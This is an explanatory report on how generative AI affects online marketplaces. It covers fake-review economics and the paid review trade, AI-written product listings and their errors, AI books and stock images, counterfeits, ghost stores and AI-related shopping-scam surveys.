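# Generative AI and the Integrity of Online Marketplaces, Reviews and Product Listings

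## How listings and reviews inform buyers, and how fake reviews are bought

An online marketplace is a website or app where independent sellers offer goods. A separate company, the platform, runs it and takes a commission. Each product has a listing, a page with its title, description, pictures, price and specifications, to which earlier customers add star ratings and written reviews. Google Maps, Yelp and Trustpilot collect reviews of restaurants, clinics and builders in much the same way. Strangers supply most of what a buyer reads on these sites. Generative AI, software that produces text or pictures on request, has made this material far cheaper to produce. Platforms now also use it to summarise reviews and answer shoppers' questions.

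Sellers were paying for fake reviews long before generative AI. The effect of AI depends on what buyers learn from honest reviews and on how far paid fakes had already made reviews unreliable.

### What the buyer cannot check

Someone buying a kettle online cannot lift it and open the lid first, or take it back to the counter if it leaks, as they could in a shop. They rely on a photograph and a description from the seller, who may know how often the kettle leaks and profits from the sale either way. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a deal knows something about the goods that the other cannot find out in time. The gap is wider for some products than for others. Buyers can check a cable's length in the specifications before paying, if the specifications are accurate, but they need to sleep on a pillow for a few weeks to judge it. Many customers never find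 out how good their vitamins were or how well a lawyer handled their case.

The harm extends beyond buyers who end up with a leaking kettle. Buyers who cannot tell good kettles from bad will pay no more than an average kettle is worth. Makers of better kettles, which usually cost more to produce, then earn too little and either leave the market or cut corners. Average quality falls, and buyers will pay even less.

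Reviews can stop that slide because the reviewer already owns the product and ordinarily gains nothing when somebody else buys it. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, cites surveys in which around 70% of consumers say reviews weigh strongly in their decisions. Reviews also affect people who never read them. According to *The Fault in the Stars* (Oak and Shafiq, 2021), a study of paid Amazon reviews, products with more positive reviews usually rank higher in a marketplace's search results.

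### What one review is worth

Suppose half the products in a category are good and half are bad. Good products get favourable reviews 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, since some buyers are easily pleased and some good products arrive damaged. Among 100 such products with one review each, 40 of the 50 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones have a favourable review. A buyer who picks one of these 50 favourably reviewed products has an 80% chance of getting a good one, compared with 50% without the review.

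The general rule is Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025), a mathematical model of buyers and sellers who meet through a platform, applies it to ratings of sellers. Write ξ for the share that is good, α for the rate at which the good ones get favourable ratings and β for the rate at which the bad ones do. Then:

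$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{favourable}) = \frac{\alpha\xi}{\alpha\xi + \beta(1-\xi)}$$

Suppose sellers of bad products buy enough fake reviews to raise β from 20% to 60%. The same 40 good products have a favourable review, but now 30 bad ones do too. A favourable review therefore raises the buyer's estimate that a product is good from 50% to only 57% (40 out of 70), rather than to 80%. Unfavourable reviews also become less informative. Because fewer bad products receive them, a product with an unfavourable review now has a 33% chance of being good, up from 20%. If β reached 80%, reviews would carry no information.

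Reading more reviews only partly makes up for fake ones. In the honest market, each favourable review multiplies the odds of a good product by four, so three independent ones raise the chance above 98%. In the corrupted market, each multiplies the odds by only four thirds, so three raise the chance to about 70%, and a buyer needs five to get the assurance that one gave in the honest market. These figures overstate the value of extra reviews in the corrupted market because they are calculated as if the reviews were independent, and a seller who buys reviews tends to buy a batch.

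By the same arithmetic, a seller's money goes furthest on a product with few genuine reviews. To raise a bad product from 20% favourable to 60%, the seller must add one fake for every genuine review, so a product with 500 genuine reviews needs 500 fakes and a new one with five needs five. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) describes how fake reviewers who work together can quickly come to dominate a product's first reviews.

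Fake reviews also hurt honest sellers, because buyers who know about the fakes will discount every favourable review, including those that a good kettle earned. Buyers who don't know will keep mistaking 57% for 80%. Few shoppers can identify the cheats. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* summarises a UCLA study whose participants were very poor at telling which products had bought reviews.

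### How the paid trade works

An honest review involves a seller, a platform, a reviewer and the buyer who reads it. The trade in paid reviews adds a broker, who takes money from sellers and finds people or accounts to post praise.

Rajvardhan Oak, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Davis, discovered the trade in fake reviews through a Facebook advertisement offering a free robot vacuum cleaner in return for a five-star review. He tried a similar offer for a $20 neck pillow, according to UC Davis' *Inside the Underground Market for Fake Amazon Reviews*. He and Zubair Shafiq then posed as willing reviewers in Facebook groups, where eight brokers, who call themselves agents, sent them lists of about 1,600 Amazon products for which sellers wanted positive reviews. They also surveyed 38 agents and 36 paid reviewers, and used what they learned to reconstruct how fake reviews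 are bought.

The agent posts a product in a Facebook group, or reaches people through Telegram, Slack, Discord or targeted advertisements. Three quarters of the reviewers in the survey came through Facebook advertisements. The reviewer finds the product on Amazon, pays the full price and sends the agent a screenshot of the order. After the parcel arrives, the reviewer posts a positive five-star review, waits for Amazon to publish it, and sends a second screenshot. The seller then refunds the purchase outside Amazon, such as through PayPal, and pays the agent a commission. The reviewer keeps the product or resells it. One reviewer told the researchers they had made over $300 in a month that way.

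Because a real customer placed a real order, the review can carry Amazon's "verified purchase" mark, which shows only that the reviewer's account bought the product there. The account's other activity looks ordinary because most of it is. Eleven of the reviewers also left bad reviews on good products they had bought for themselves, to make their profiles look balanced. This lowered the ratings of sellers who had no part in the scheme.

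Agents earned an average of $4.42 per review. They lived mostly in low-income countries, notably Bangladesh and Pakistan, and earned an average of about $100 a month from other work. The reviewers lived in the United States, Britain and Canada, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. The respondents were active members of Facebook groups who agreed to answer a survey in English, so the findings describe one service aimed at Amazon better than the fake-review trade as a whole.

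Agents wanted long reviews, and one reviewer reported an offer of an extra $5 for more than 200 words and another $5 for a picture or video. Several reviewers ignored the advice on length because they found it hard to invent so much praise. A language model (an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that reads and writes text on request) can write such reviews for almost nothing, but the scheme still requires an order, a delivery and a refund.

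Amazon runs a similar but legitimate programme called Vine, in which sellers give free products to invited reviewers, who are supposed to give an honest opinion. Vine and the underground service both produce incentivised reviews, meaning reviews given in return for money, a refund or a free product, but the underground service also guarantees five stars.

Where a site does not require a purchase before a review, a broker can rent out accounts to post reviews without sending a parcel. Which?, a British consumer organisation, tested this in 2022 by inventing a company, Gold Lion Labs, and buying reviews for it. Brokers charged as little as £4 a review, according to Which?'s *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*. Within three weeks the company had 19 five-star reviews on Trustpilot and a score of 4.6, one point above the average for its category. On Facebook, the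 19 profiles that had praised Gold Lion Labs had also reviewed 168 other businesses, and all 19 had given five stars to the same Mexican restaurant in Oregon. One broker claimed in its advertising to have supplied nearly 16,000 reviews for 570 customers.

Other sellers of reviews quote similar prices. The trade publication Finance Magnates found a website offering one Trustpilot review for $10 and a thousand for $3,997, or about $4 each. It also described sellers on a marketing forum who offered reviews at $5 to $15 each, posted from accounts old enough to pass as ordinary users, and would mix in a few negative reviews on request. Facebook groups remained a main meeting place for the trade. Which?'s *Facebook still infiltrated by soon to be illegal fake review factories* reported that in 2023, 14 groups with more than 62,000 members in total traded reviews for Amazon, Google and Trustpilot.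 In October 2024 Amazon (2024) announced that it and Google had filed parallel lawsuits against Bigboostup.com, a website that sold fake reviews for both companies' pages.

### The trade in 2026

Osborne's October 2026 report describes a market similar to the one these earlier investigators found. Sellers still solicit five-star reviews on Facebook in return for free products or commissions, and specialised websites coordinate the posting, by people or by bots. The businesses buying fake reviews now go well beyond overseas vendors of cheap goods, and Osborne cites reports of Canadian professional practices paying for Google reviews.

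The same is true in Singapore, where six businesses, including a law firm, a funeral home and a private investigator, had used two suppliers of fake reviews, according to *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026), an investigation by the local broadcaster CNA. Rahman (2026), in *Inside Singapore's fake review trade*, found offers at S$1 to S$2. Many of these businesses sell services that clients can hardly judge even afterwards, and a stranger's recommendation counts most for such services.

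In its largest case so far, Singapore's competition regulator alleges that one man sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses. He generated the text with AI but still relied on people with accounts to post it, whom he recruited on Telegram and paid, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). He also gave clients a dashboard for managing their ratings. CNA's *Around 100 businesses caught buying fake reviews in largest probe* (2026) reported that 45 of the businesses admitted buying reviews and will have to apologise publicly.

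Brokers sell negative reviews as well as positive ones. Foran (2026) reports in *Did these high-profile Hollywood celebrities really provide online reviews* that rings abroad offer negative reviews for use against competitors, and also covers a Toronto window company whose page carried reviews under the names of film stars. Chen (2026) describes in *Gain City flooded with negative 1-star Google reviews over 2 weeks* how, in June 2026, the Singapore electrical chain received a flood of one-star Google reviews over two weeks, along with offers to remove them for a fee.

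Osborne argues that honest sellers are tempted to start buying reviews themselves because they have no recourse against rivals who cheat. According to the report, teaching shoppers to be careful is unlikely to help much. It recommends that regulators require review sites to detect and report fakes and punish those behind them, and require social networks to vet advertisers and block the relevant searches. It also recommends that platforms try review systems that give sellers less reason to cheat.

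Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up. The Bureau has made no finding, and in March 2026 an appeal court denied it Amazon data it had sought for the case, according to Canadian Grocer's *Competition Bureau loses bid for Amazon data in fake reviews case* (2026). *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* presents a simple model in which a platform gains from inflating ratings, up to the point where buyers and sellers react. The model suggests that such an interest is possible in theory, but it is not evidence of what Amazon does.

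### Who wrote it, and whether it happened

A fake review misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described, regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote it. Fake reviews are easily confused with AI-written ones, but people and language models both write fake reviews, and both also write reviews that describe real experiences.

Most reviewers have always written about real experiences. One client of a London law firm paid more than £1,000 for help with a work visa, got terrible service and said so on Google and Facebook. According to Which?, the firm offered the client £300 to remove the review.

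A person can also write about an experience that never took place. Before generative AI was in common use, BuzzFeed News reported on paid Amazon reviewers, including a man who reviewed an iPhone case although he did not own an iPhone, and then received a $10 refund and a $3 payment.

A review written with AI can describe a real experience. Some non-native English speakers use AI to get the language of their reviews right, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*. Such a review is AI-assisted because the customer used AI to draft or polish an account of something that happened. If the model produced most of the text, the review is also AI-written, but it is still not fake.

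A language model can also write up an experience that nobody reported. A Singapore car-detailing firm admitted using ChatGPT to write five-star reviews, which it posted under its customers' names with their registration numbers and photographs of their cars, according to *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025), a statement from the competition regulator, CCCS. The customers and the work on their cars were real, but the firm made up the opinions. It was found out when one customer came across a review she had never written.

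Payment can make even an accurate review useless to the next buyer. A reviewer who takes a refund for a neck pillow may honestly like it, but a bad pillow would have received the same five stars. In the formula, this means α and β are equal.

Platforms disagree on whether customers may use AI to write reviews. Amazon and Trustpilot told ABC News that they would allow AI-assisted reviews if the reviews reflect a genuine experience. Yelp requires reviewers to write their own copy, so a truthful review that a customer had ChatGPT write is acceptable on Amazon but breaks Yelp's guidelines.

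## Product listings written and illustrated with generative AI

Platforms disagree about AI in reviews, but Amazon and eBay both encourage it in listings and build the software for their sellers. eBay has made it the default for some sellers. A marketplace earns a commission on each sale, so it gains when someone lists an old coat they would otherwise not have bothered to describe. Buyers gain too, if the listing describes the coat accurately.

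### From a photograph to a published page

On Amazon, a seller types a few words about the product, uploads a picture, or gives a link to a page on their own website. According to Amazon's *Product listings with gen AI*, a language model then writes the title, bullet points and description, drawing on Amazon's data about how customers shop. The seller can edit the draft before approving it, and Amazon then publishes it. A second service, Enhance My Listing, suggests changes to existing listings, and the seller can accept, alter or decline each suggestion.

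The eBay app first prompts the seller to take particular photographs, then fills in the title, the category and the "item specifics" (fields such as brand, colour and material) and suggests a price based on recent sales. The description stays blank unless the seller opens that field, and eBay copies the title into it if the seller never does, according to *Magical Listing Revisited*, the marketplace reporter Liz Morton's test of the tool in early 2026. Other eBay software can replace the background of a photograph, such as a kitchen floor, with a professional-looking one, according to eBay's *Ensuring Small Businesses Benefit from the AI Revolution*.

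By March 2024, more than 100,000 sellers had used Amazon's generative AI listing tools, and they had approved nearly 80% of the drafts with minimal edits, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Introduces GenAI to Create Product Listings From Sellers' Websites*. At least 1.3 million sellers have now used the tools, and they accept more than 90% of drafts, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon uses AI to make its marketplace more efficient*. In 2025, independent sellers used them to make over 12 million listings, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Sellers Gain Sales and Cut Costs With AI Tools*.

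eBay's numbers are larger, perhaps because every second-hand item needs a listing of its own. In April 2025 Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported more than 100 million eBay listings made with AI. The total has since passed 300 million, and eBay says sellers add more than 500,000 a day.

Generative AI can save a small business a lot of time. One maker of canvas bags told Amazon that a listing used to take him an hour and now takes under 15 minutes. The co-owner of a gift shop with more than a thousand listings redid the whole catalogue in hours instead of weeks, according to PPC Land. Amazon picked both sellers to promote its tools, so they are unlikely to be typical.

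eBay's chief executive, Jamie Iannone, makes a broader claim. He told Fortune that Americans who use the tool each list 50% more items, as reported by Brady (2026), in *eBay CEO Jamie Iannone's playbook embraces Gen Z and a cautious approach*. Some of that difference may come from who uses it, since a person with a full wardrobe to clear has more reason to try it than a person selling one lamp.

None of the companies' figures measure accuracy. Amazon's 90% acceptance rate could mean that the drafts are good or that sellers accept them without checking carefully. Amazon's tool writes over 70% of the content a listing requires, often from one photograph or a short phrase, so a seller who does not read the draft closely is taking responsibility for a page they mostly did not write.

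### Where errors enter

A photograph of a jumper shows that it is blue, but not whether it is wool, what it measures across the chest or whether it has shrunk. To fill in those details, a model has to use information from the seller, data on similar products or a guess, and the finished listing looks the same in all three cases.

If the software misidentifies an item, the error carries through to the rest of the listing. Morton photographed a used mousepad with a sea turtle on it. The software recognised the turtle and marked the item as used, but it identified the mousepad as a ceramic decorative plaque and filled in the title, item specifics and description accordingly. When she deleted the draft and took another picture, it identified the mousepad as a fridge magnet. It handled a Starbucks mug correctly. One person's test of a handful of items cannot establish an error rate, but other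 sellers made similar complaints when eBay extended the tool to more accounts in August 2026. Morton reports in *Magical Listing AI Expansion & Item Page Image Test Throw eBay Users* that some sellers said they deleted the generated titles and wrote their own, and that the job took as long as before.

Sellers' own checks of the draft are the main safeguard, and some sellers skip them. In January 2024 Amazon was selling a dresser whose name began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request", as Tangermann reported in *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*. The seller had evidently asked ChatGPT for a product name and pasted its refusal into the title field. The listing also described two drawers, but the picture showed three. The description of a set of outdoor chairs had blanks where their uses should have been. The listing for what looked like a piece of hose included a refusal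 on the grounds that the request involved trademarked brand names, so the seller had probably asked for text that used another company's brand.

The same messages turned up on eBay. *Sorry I cannot fulfill this request as it goes against OpenAI's use* (ChannelX, 2024) attributes them to sellers who generate thousands of titles and descriptions in bulk and publish them unchecked. Amazon removed the listings and said it was improving its systems. The OECD logged the case in its public record of AI incidents as *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* (2024).

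Amazon could easily find the listings that contained refusal messages because anyone can search for that text. Software has more trouble catching a listing that mentions two drawers when the picture shows three. If a description presents polyester as cotton, a filter has no sign of the error until a buyer complains. The refusal messages are therefore good evidence that some sellers published text without reading it, but they don't show how many ordinary-looking listings contain mistakes.

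Platforms can also add errors after the seller has finished a listing. Morton's *eBay Main Street Touts AI For Small Business* describes a test in which eBay put generated pictures of fashion models into sellers' listings without asking them. One seller found that the picture had changed the garment's sleeves and collar. The sellers could not opt out, and eBay holds sellers responsible for a listing's accuracy even when eBay's software wrote the text. These errors are unintentional, but a dishonest seller can use the same kind of software to make pictures of goods they have never owned.

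### A trial with 4.8 million shoppers

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether generated descriptions help buyers. It analyses seven experiments, including one on product descriptions, at one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms.

The platform chose about 45,000 products at random from the goods it sells itself. It buys its goods mainly from Chinese vendors, who tend to present products in pictures containing a little Chinese text. As a result, nearly half of the platform's own goods had little or no written description, a handicap with foreign shoppers who expect a list of features. A model wrote descriptions in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Korean. For a week in December 2023 in each language, shoppers who opened one of these product pages were randomly shown either the existing page or the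 same page with the generated description added to any human-written text, with half in each group. About 4.8 million people took part.

Sales per shopper rose by 2.1%, or about one cent on a base of 50 cents. The base was low because only about 4% of the shoppers bought anything. The gain came from extra buyers, roughly one for every 1,800 shoppers who saw the generated text. Average order size did not change significantly.

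Persuasive but inaccurate descriptions could have produced the same rise in sales, so Fang and colleagues also examined returns and ratings. Returns should have gone up if the generated text had misled many buyers, but over the following year the share of orders returned was 3.9% lower in the group that saw it. The share of four- and five-star ratings did not change significantly.

However, returns and ratings are indirect measures of accuracy. The average order was under $12, and many people will keep a disappointing item at that price rather than mail it back. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that returns may understate dissatisfaction for this reason. Two of the five authors were also consultants for the platform, and a third was an employee.

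The result may not fully carry over to a marketplace of independent sellers. The platform was describing its own stock and would have had to deal with the returns, so it had good reason to get the details right. An independent seller with 5,000 generated listings and an account they can abandon has much less reason to do so. Many of these products would also have had almost no description without AI. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can help a seller who has good products but cannot write in the buyer's language, and weaker evidence that it improves a page that a competent person has already written.

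Another of the experiments supports that caution. For twelve days in January 2024, the platform used AI to rewrite the titles of some products it advertised on Google and kept the sellers' titles for others, 1.2 million products in all. Sales were 4.5% lower with the rewritten titles, a difference that could be due to chance, and the advertisements received fewer views and clicks. The platform had not adapted the model to advertising, and Fang and colleagues think the model left out words that shoppers search for.

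### Books on the Kindle store

A language model can write both a book and its product listing. About 100,000 new e-books a month appeared on Amazon between 2020 and 2022. By late 2025 the number had passed 300,000, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), which summarizes work by the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel.

Reimers and Waldfogel ran AI detection on more than 50,000 randomly chosen titles. They found practically no AI use in books published up to 2022, AI use in 30% of those from 2023, and in more than 60% at some point during 2025, according to a passage quoted by Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog. AI detectors judge a text by its wording alone and make mistakes, but those mistakes would not easily explain the increase over time. If 60% of 300,000 books contain AI text, the remaining 120,000 are close to the monthly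 total before ChatGPT, so the AI books seem mostly to have added to the human-written ones rather than replaced them.

The latest version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) finds that average usage of new books fell, whether measured by the number of reader ratings or by sales rank, and that average star ratings fell too. The larger number of releases partly makes up for this. If a category goes from 1,000 new books a month to 3,000 that are worse on average, the 200th-best of the 3,000 can still be better than the 200th-best of the 1,000, because there are three times as many chances for a decent book to turn up. This is roughly what happened outside the top 100 books in each category, while the top 100 did not improve.

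The two economists have lowered their estimate of how much readers gain from AI books. In January 2026, in an earlier version titled *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, they calculated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus (the value readers get from books beyond the price they pay) by a quarter to a half. By May, their estimate was about 5% for the growth in releases so far and about 10% if releases stayed at their peak. The latest version describes the gain from AI books only as modest. Even a modest gain depends on readers being able to skip the bad books easily.

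Since September 2023, Amazon has required anyone who publishes through Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to tell the company about AI-generated text, images or translations. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* count material as AI-generated if a tool created it, even if the author then edited it heavily. Authors who write the text themselves and use AI only to polish it or come up with ideas don't have to disclose this. About a week after introducing the rule, Amazon cut the number of new titles an account can publish to three a day, with exceptions on request, Publishers Weekly reported. Amazon said at the time that it had seen no spike in publishing and was acting to prevent abuse. Publishing grew fastest in 2024 and 2025, after the limit took effect. This is not very surprising, since the limit still allows each account more than a thousand books a year.

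The disclosure rule does little for buyers because it requires publishers to inform Amazon but not readers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,419 novels in popular genres such as romance and crime, nearly all self-published, that Amazon sold between 2023 and 2026. None had a disclosure about whether it contained AI text. The researchers obtained the full text of every book, ran it through an AI-text detector and matched it to daily sales records.

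A fifth of the books were more than 25% AI text by the detector's estimate. They accounted for 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue, so on average they sold worse than the rest. Their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one sold over 80,000 copies and took in $643,000 before Amazon's commission.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that this influx dilutes the market, with books arriving faster than readers' spending grows, so that each one earns less. They report that the number of books with sales in a given quarter grew 19-fold while quarterly revenue grew only ninefold. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023, so the number on sale was bound to grow rapidly as titles accumulated. Their comparison of earnings per book up to 90 days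 after release is more convincing. Among books with no detected AI text, these earnings fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI use began latest and was least common, and revenue for these books rose by 35%.

That seems at odds with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that human-written books have held steady in number and quality. Both could be right, because Reimers and Waldfogel looked at e-books of every kind, and books replace one another most easily in genre fiction. Many genre fiction readers also subscribe to Kindle Unlimited, which lets them borrow from a shared catalogue. Human-written books had a smaller lead over AI books in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited, although other differences between those genres could also contribute.

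When a book has no AI label, readers have to guess whether AI wrote it, and some state their suspicions in reviews. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of the reviews. The figure was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books, where reviewers pointed to generated pictures and authors who did not seem to exist. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" simply as an insult for shallow writing. Since people generally do little better than chance at recognising AI prose, a single accusation is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger when several reviewers of one book independently cite the same kind of sign, such as leftover chatbot replies. Star ratings can hide these suspicions, since the book that drew the most suspicion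 averaged 4.1 stars, although reviewers said in half of its critical reviews that AI had written it.

### Pictures for sale

In December 2022, a large stock-image site, where businesses and journalists license pictures, began accepting AI images on the condition that artists label them. Buyers can see the labels, and an artist who lies about using AI can lose their account and every image in it. Because of copyright concerns, the site kept AI images out of its collection of pictures that feature real brands.

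That exception gave researchers a comparison group. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, treated 1,841 search keywords as separate markets. AI images could enter markets like "tennis ball" but not ones like "Starbucks". The researchers measured how much each kind of market changed after December 2022 and took the difference between the two changes as the effect of AI, a method called difference-in-differences. It works if the two kinds of market would otherwise have followed similar trends, as they broadly had before the rule changed. It could understate the harm to human artists, since someone who left the site altogether would disappear from both kinds of market.

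The newest estimates appeared in May 2026 in the abstract of a talk in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). In these estimates, the number of new images rose by 136% and total sales by 82%, while sales of images made without AI fell by 28% and the number of active artists working without it by 29%. A year earlier, Goldberg and Lam had estimated increases of 78% in images and 39% in sales. The sizes are therefore uncertain, but in both versions the market grew while human artists did worse.

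Buyers seem to have benefited. They could see which images were AI-generated and bought them anyway, and lower prices do not explain this because the site charges the same for every image. Goldberg and Lam also estimate that average quality rose by 10%, but they score quality with a model they trained on images that sold before AI arrived, which would favour AI images that imitate old bestsellers. The two versions of their paper also differ on variety. The 2025 paper reports that variety rose by about 30%, while the 2026 abstract describes AI images as heavily concentrated in a narrow range of styles and subjects. The later result is consistent with the common complaint about large numbers of near-identical pictures.

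In the 2025 paper, AI took over small niche markets almost completely, while artists who photograph people lost less. A picture of a recognisable person needs a signed release, and nobody can sign one for a face generated by AI. Goldberg told Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, that the artists who left were probably the weaker ones, and that he was not sure whether their departure was a bad thing.

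Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, also posted significantly less after a popular image generator came out if they did not take up AI themselves. Comic artists cut back less, since a comic has to keep the same style from one panel to the next. The decline was steepest among illustrators who drew characters from franchises that AI images had flooded, such as Pokémon. The paper also found that illustrators more exposed to AI began to avoid the tags common on AI images and to draw characters from a wider range of franchises.

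## Counterfeit goods, fake shops and generated photographs

The software that helps an honest seller describe a coat can also describe a counterfeit coat, or one that does not exist. Counterfeiters sell imitations under a brand's name or something close to it. Fake shops are websites that take money for goods they misdescribe or never send. Both are much older than generative AI. In *Mapping Global Trade in Fakes 2025*, the OECD and the EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, estimated that counterfeits made up $467 billion of world trade in 2021, or 2.3% of imports, close to their estimate of $464 billion for 2019. Both figures rest on customs seizures made before ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show how much generative AI has added to the trade.

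### Selling an imitation

A counterfeiter's listing has to make the brand recognisable to shoppers, who would not otherwise pay the price, without the platform's software detecting it.

Counterfeiters usually start from the brand's own page and keep its measurements, materials and tone, so a shopper who compares the two sees nothing odd. If the brand name would set off a trademark filter, they can leave it out and rely on the photograph to identify the product. Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026) describes counterfeits whose sellers altered or hid the logos in their pictures to escape detection. Sellers also list one product many times so that the other listings stay up when the platform removes one, and they replace it with a reworded version.

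In July 2024, Netcraft, a cybersecurity company that tracks fraudulent websites, first saw fake shops with product descriptions written by a language model, according to E-Commerce Times. The operators had taken descriptions from Amazon and similar sites. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that they used the models to reword the text just enough to get past software that looks for duplicates, and to add keywords that help a page rank in searches. Some forgot to delete parts of their instructions to the model.

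Netcraft studied separate websites rather than counterfeits on marketplaces, but counterfeiters can use reworded text for the same purpose. A platform can find a hundred listings that share a sentence by searching for it, but if a model has worded each listing differently, the platform needs some other link between them, such as shared photographs or a shared bank account.

### The costs that remain

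AI also makes translations, product pictures, advertising videos and websites cheaper. In CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, Harrison Tang, a co-founder of the data company Spokeo, says AI makes building a website very easy.

AI helps much less with the rest of the business. Someone still has to make the counterfeit goods and ship them. A marketplace seller also needs an account in the name of a person who can pass an identity check, and a way to collect money before the customer's bank reverses the payment. Seller accounts are hard enough to get that brokers trade in them. The brokers recruit or trick people into opening accounts in their own names, which other sellers use as a front. Amazon reports that Chinese police, working with the company, detained 151 of these brokers in 2025. Similarly, AI could write reviews for the Singapore man accused of selling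 them, but he had to pay people with accounts to post them.

A fake shop with its own website also has to attract customers. In the University of Virginia's *Fake Web Stores Are on the Rise*, an expert at the university explains that anyone can set up a shop page, but it is hard to bring in visitors while competing with well-known brands. Many operators pay for advertising. Gen Digital, the company behind Norton antivirus, found that fake shops relied on Facebook and TikTok advertisements rather than spam email. AI may make this spending more effective, because an operator can generate many versions of an advertisement and keep the ones that sell. In Tuoi Tre News' *Fake gifts, real losses as AI ads proliferate* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, digital media expert Christina Inge describes scammers testing "hundreds of ad variations to find the audience for the fake".

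A shop that never sends anything has no goods to make or ship, so AI can do a larger share of its work and should help it more than it helps counterfeiters, although nobody seems to have measured the difference. Scammers can also set up many shops by simple copying, with little need for AI. ScamWatchHQ's *Inside a Network of 20,000+ Fake Shops* (2026) describes an operation, mapped by the security company Malwarebytes, that ran its shops from 36 internet addresses and used the same templates for all of them, with different brand names pasted in.

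### Ghost stores

A ghost store is an online shop that poses as a local business but operates from somewhere else, usually overseas. In July 2025 Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, issued public warnings about four of them, including Everly Melbourne and Double Bay Boutique. It alleges that the operators were not based where they claimed, were not about to close down, and were selling poor-quality clothes and shoes that a supplier shipped directly to the customer.

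The typical ghost store claims to be a small boutique whose owners have to close for financial reasons, with a closing sale that "ends tonight". The site may show generated portraits of the owners or their staff. It carries only glowing reviews, while customers complain on Trustpilot. Shoppers receive cheap, mass-produced clothes at an inflated price, and the store may offer those who object a partial refund if they pay to send the item to an overseas warehouse. By July 2025 the ACCC estimated that it had received at least 360 reports about 60 such retailers since the start of the year. The Guardian found more than 140 in an investigation the same year, including some that sold counterfeit sports labels and some that sent nothing.

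Sellers also use this trick outside Australia and with other kinds of shop. News Radio 1470's *Businesses Using AI To Trick Customers By Pretending To Be Struggling Shops* (2026) describes sites that use generated pictures, videos and life stories to pass as craftspeople or family stores, and sell low-quality imports at higher prices.

A ghost store could do most of this with stock photographs and a made-up story, but generated pictures are harder to trace. The ACCC recommends a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, because many ghost stores take product photographs from sites that sell the same item for much less. The search doesn't help if the picture is new and has no other copies. Checks on the business itself, such as looking up its registration and address, still work. The consumer organisation Consumer NZ also suggests looking at the payment options,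 since a fake shop may offer only one.

Ghost stores close and reappear under new names, often with a different suburb in the name. National regulators have little power over operators abroad, so the ACCC has asked companies that supply the advertising and shop software to act. It wrote to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and to Shopify, whose software many of the stores appear to use. AAP, Australia's national news agency, reported that governments could also try to block the advertisements.

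Ryan Billington, a 20-year-old who sells posters from New Zealand, sued Shopify and two websites in Australia in May 2026. He alleges that the sites copied his designs 3,929 times and that Shopify never responded to his 45 infringement notices or his solicitor's request to take the sites down, according to Shopifreaks' *Poster designer sues Shopify in Australia over ghost stores* (2026). His complaint is about copying, which doesn't require AI.

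### What the scam figures count

Shortly before Black Friday 2026, news outlets reported that more than one in four shoppers had experienced an AI-related shopping scam in the past year. The figure comes from Malwarebytes, which published it on its website on 17 November in a press release and a longer article about AI and holiday shopping. The company surveyed 1,500 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 28% reported such a scam. Bot Mutiny's *Fake stores can look ready for your holiday order* (2026) points out that the survey took place in March, so it does not cover the 2026 holiday season.

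CyberSec24's *AI-Generated Fake Stores Target Holiday Shoppers* (2026) reports that some survey respondents received goods that looked very different from the pictures, and others paid a professional-looking site that never sent the order. These are shoppers' own accounts and do not prove that AI was involved. Dishonest sellers used both tactics before generative AI, and shoppers cannot reliably tell whether a misleading picture came from an AI model, an editing program or a photograph of a better product.

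In *More than one in four shoppers report AI-related shopping scams*, Toneguzzi (2026) writes that 42% of Generation Z shoppers reported such scams, compared with 9% of baby boomers and older people. Younger people may encounter more of these scams because they shop more through social media. They may also be quicker to blame AI for a bad purchase, or older people may be worse at noticing when AI is involved. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Malwarebytes also sells security software and recommended its own link checker alongside the findings.

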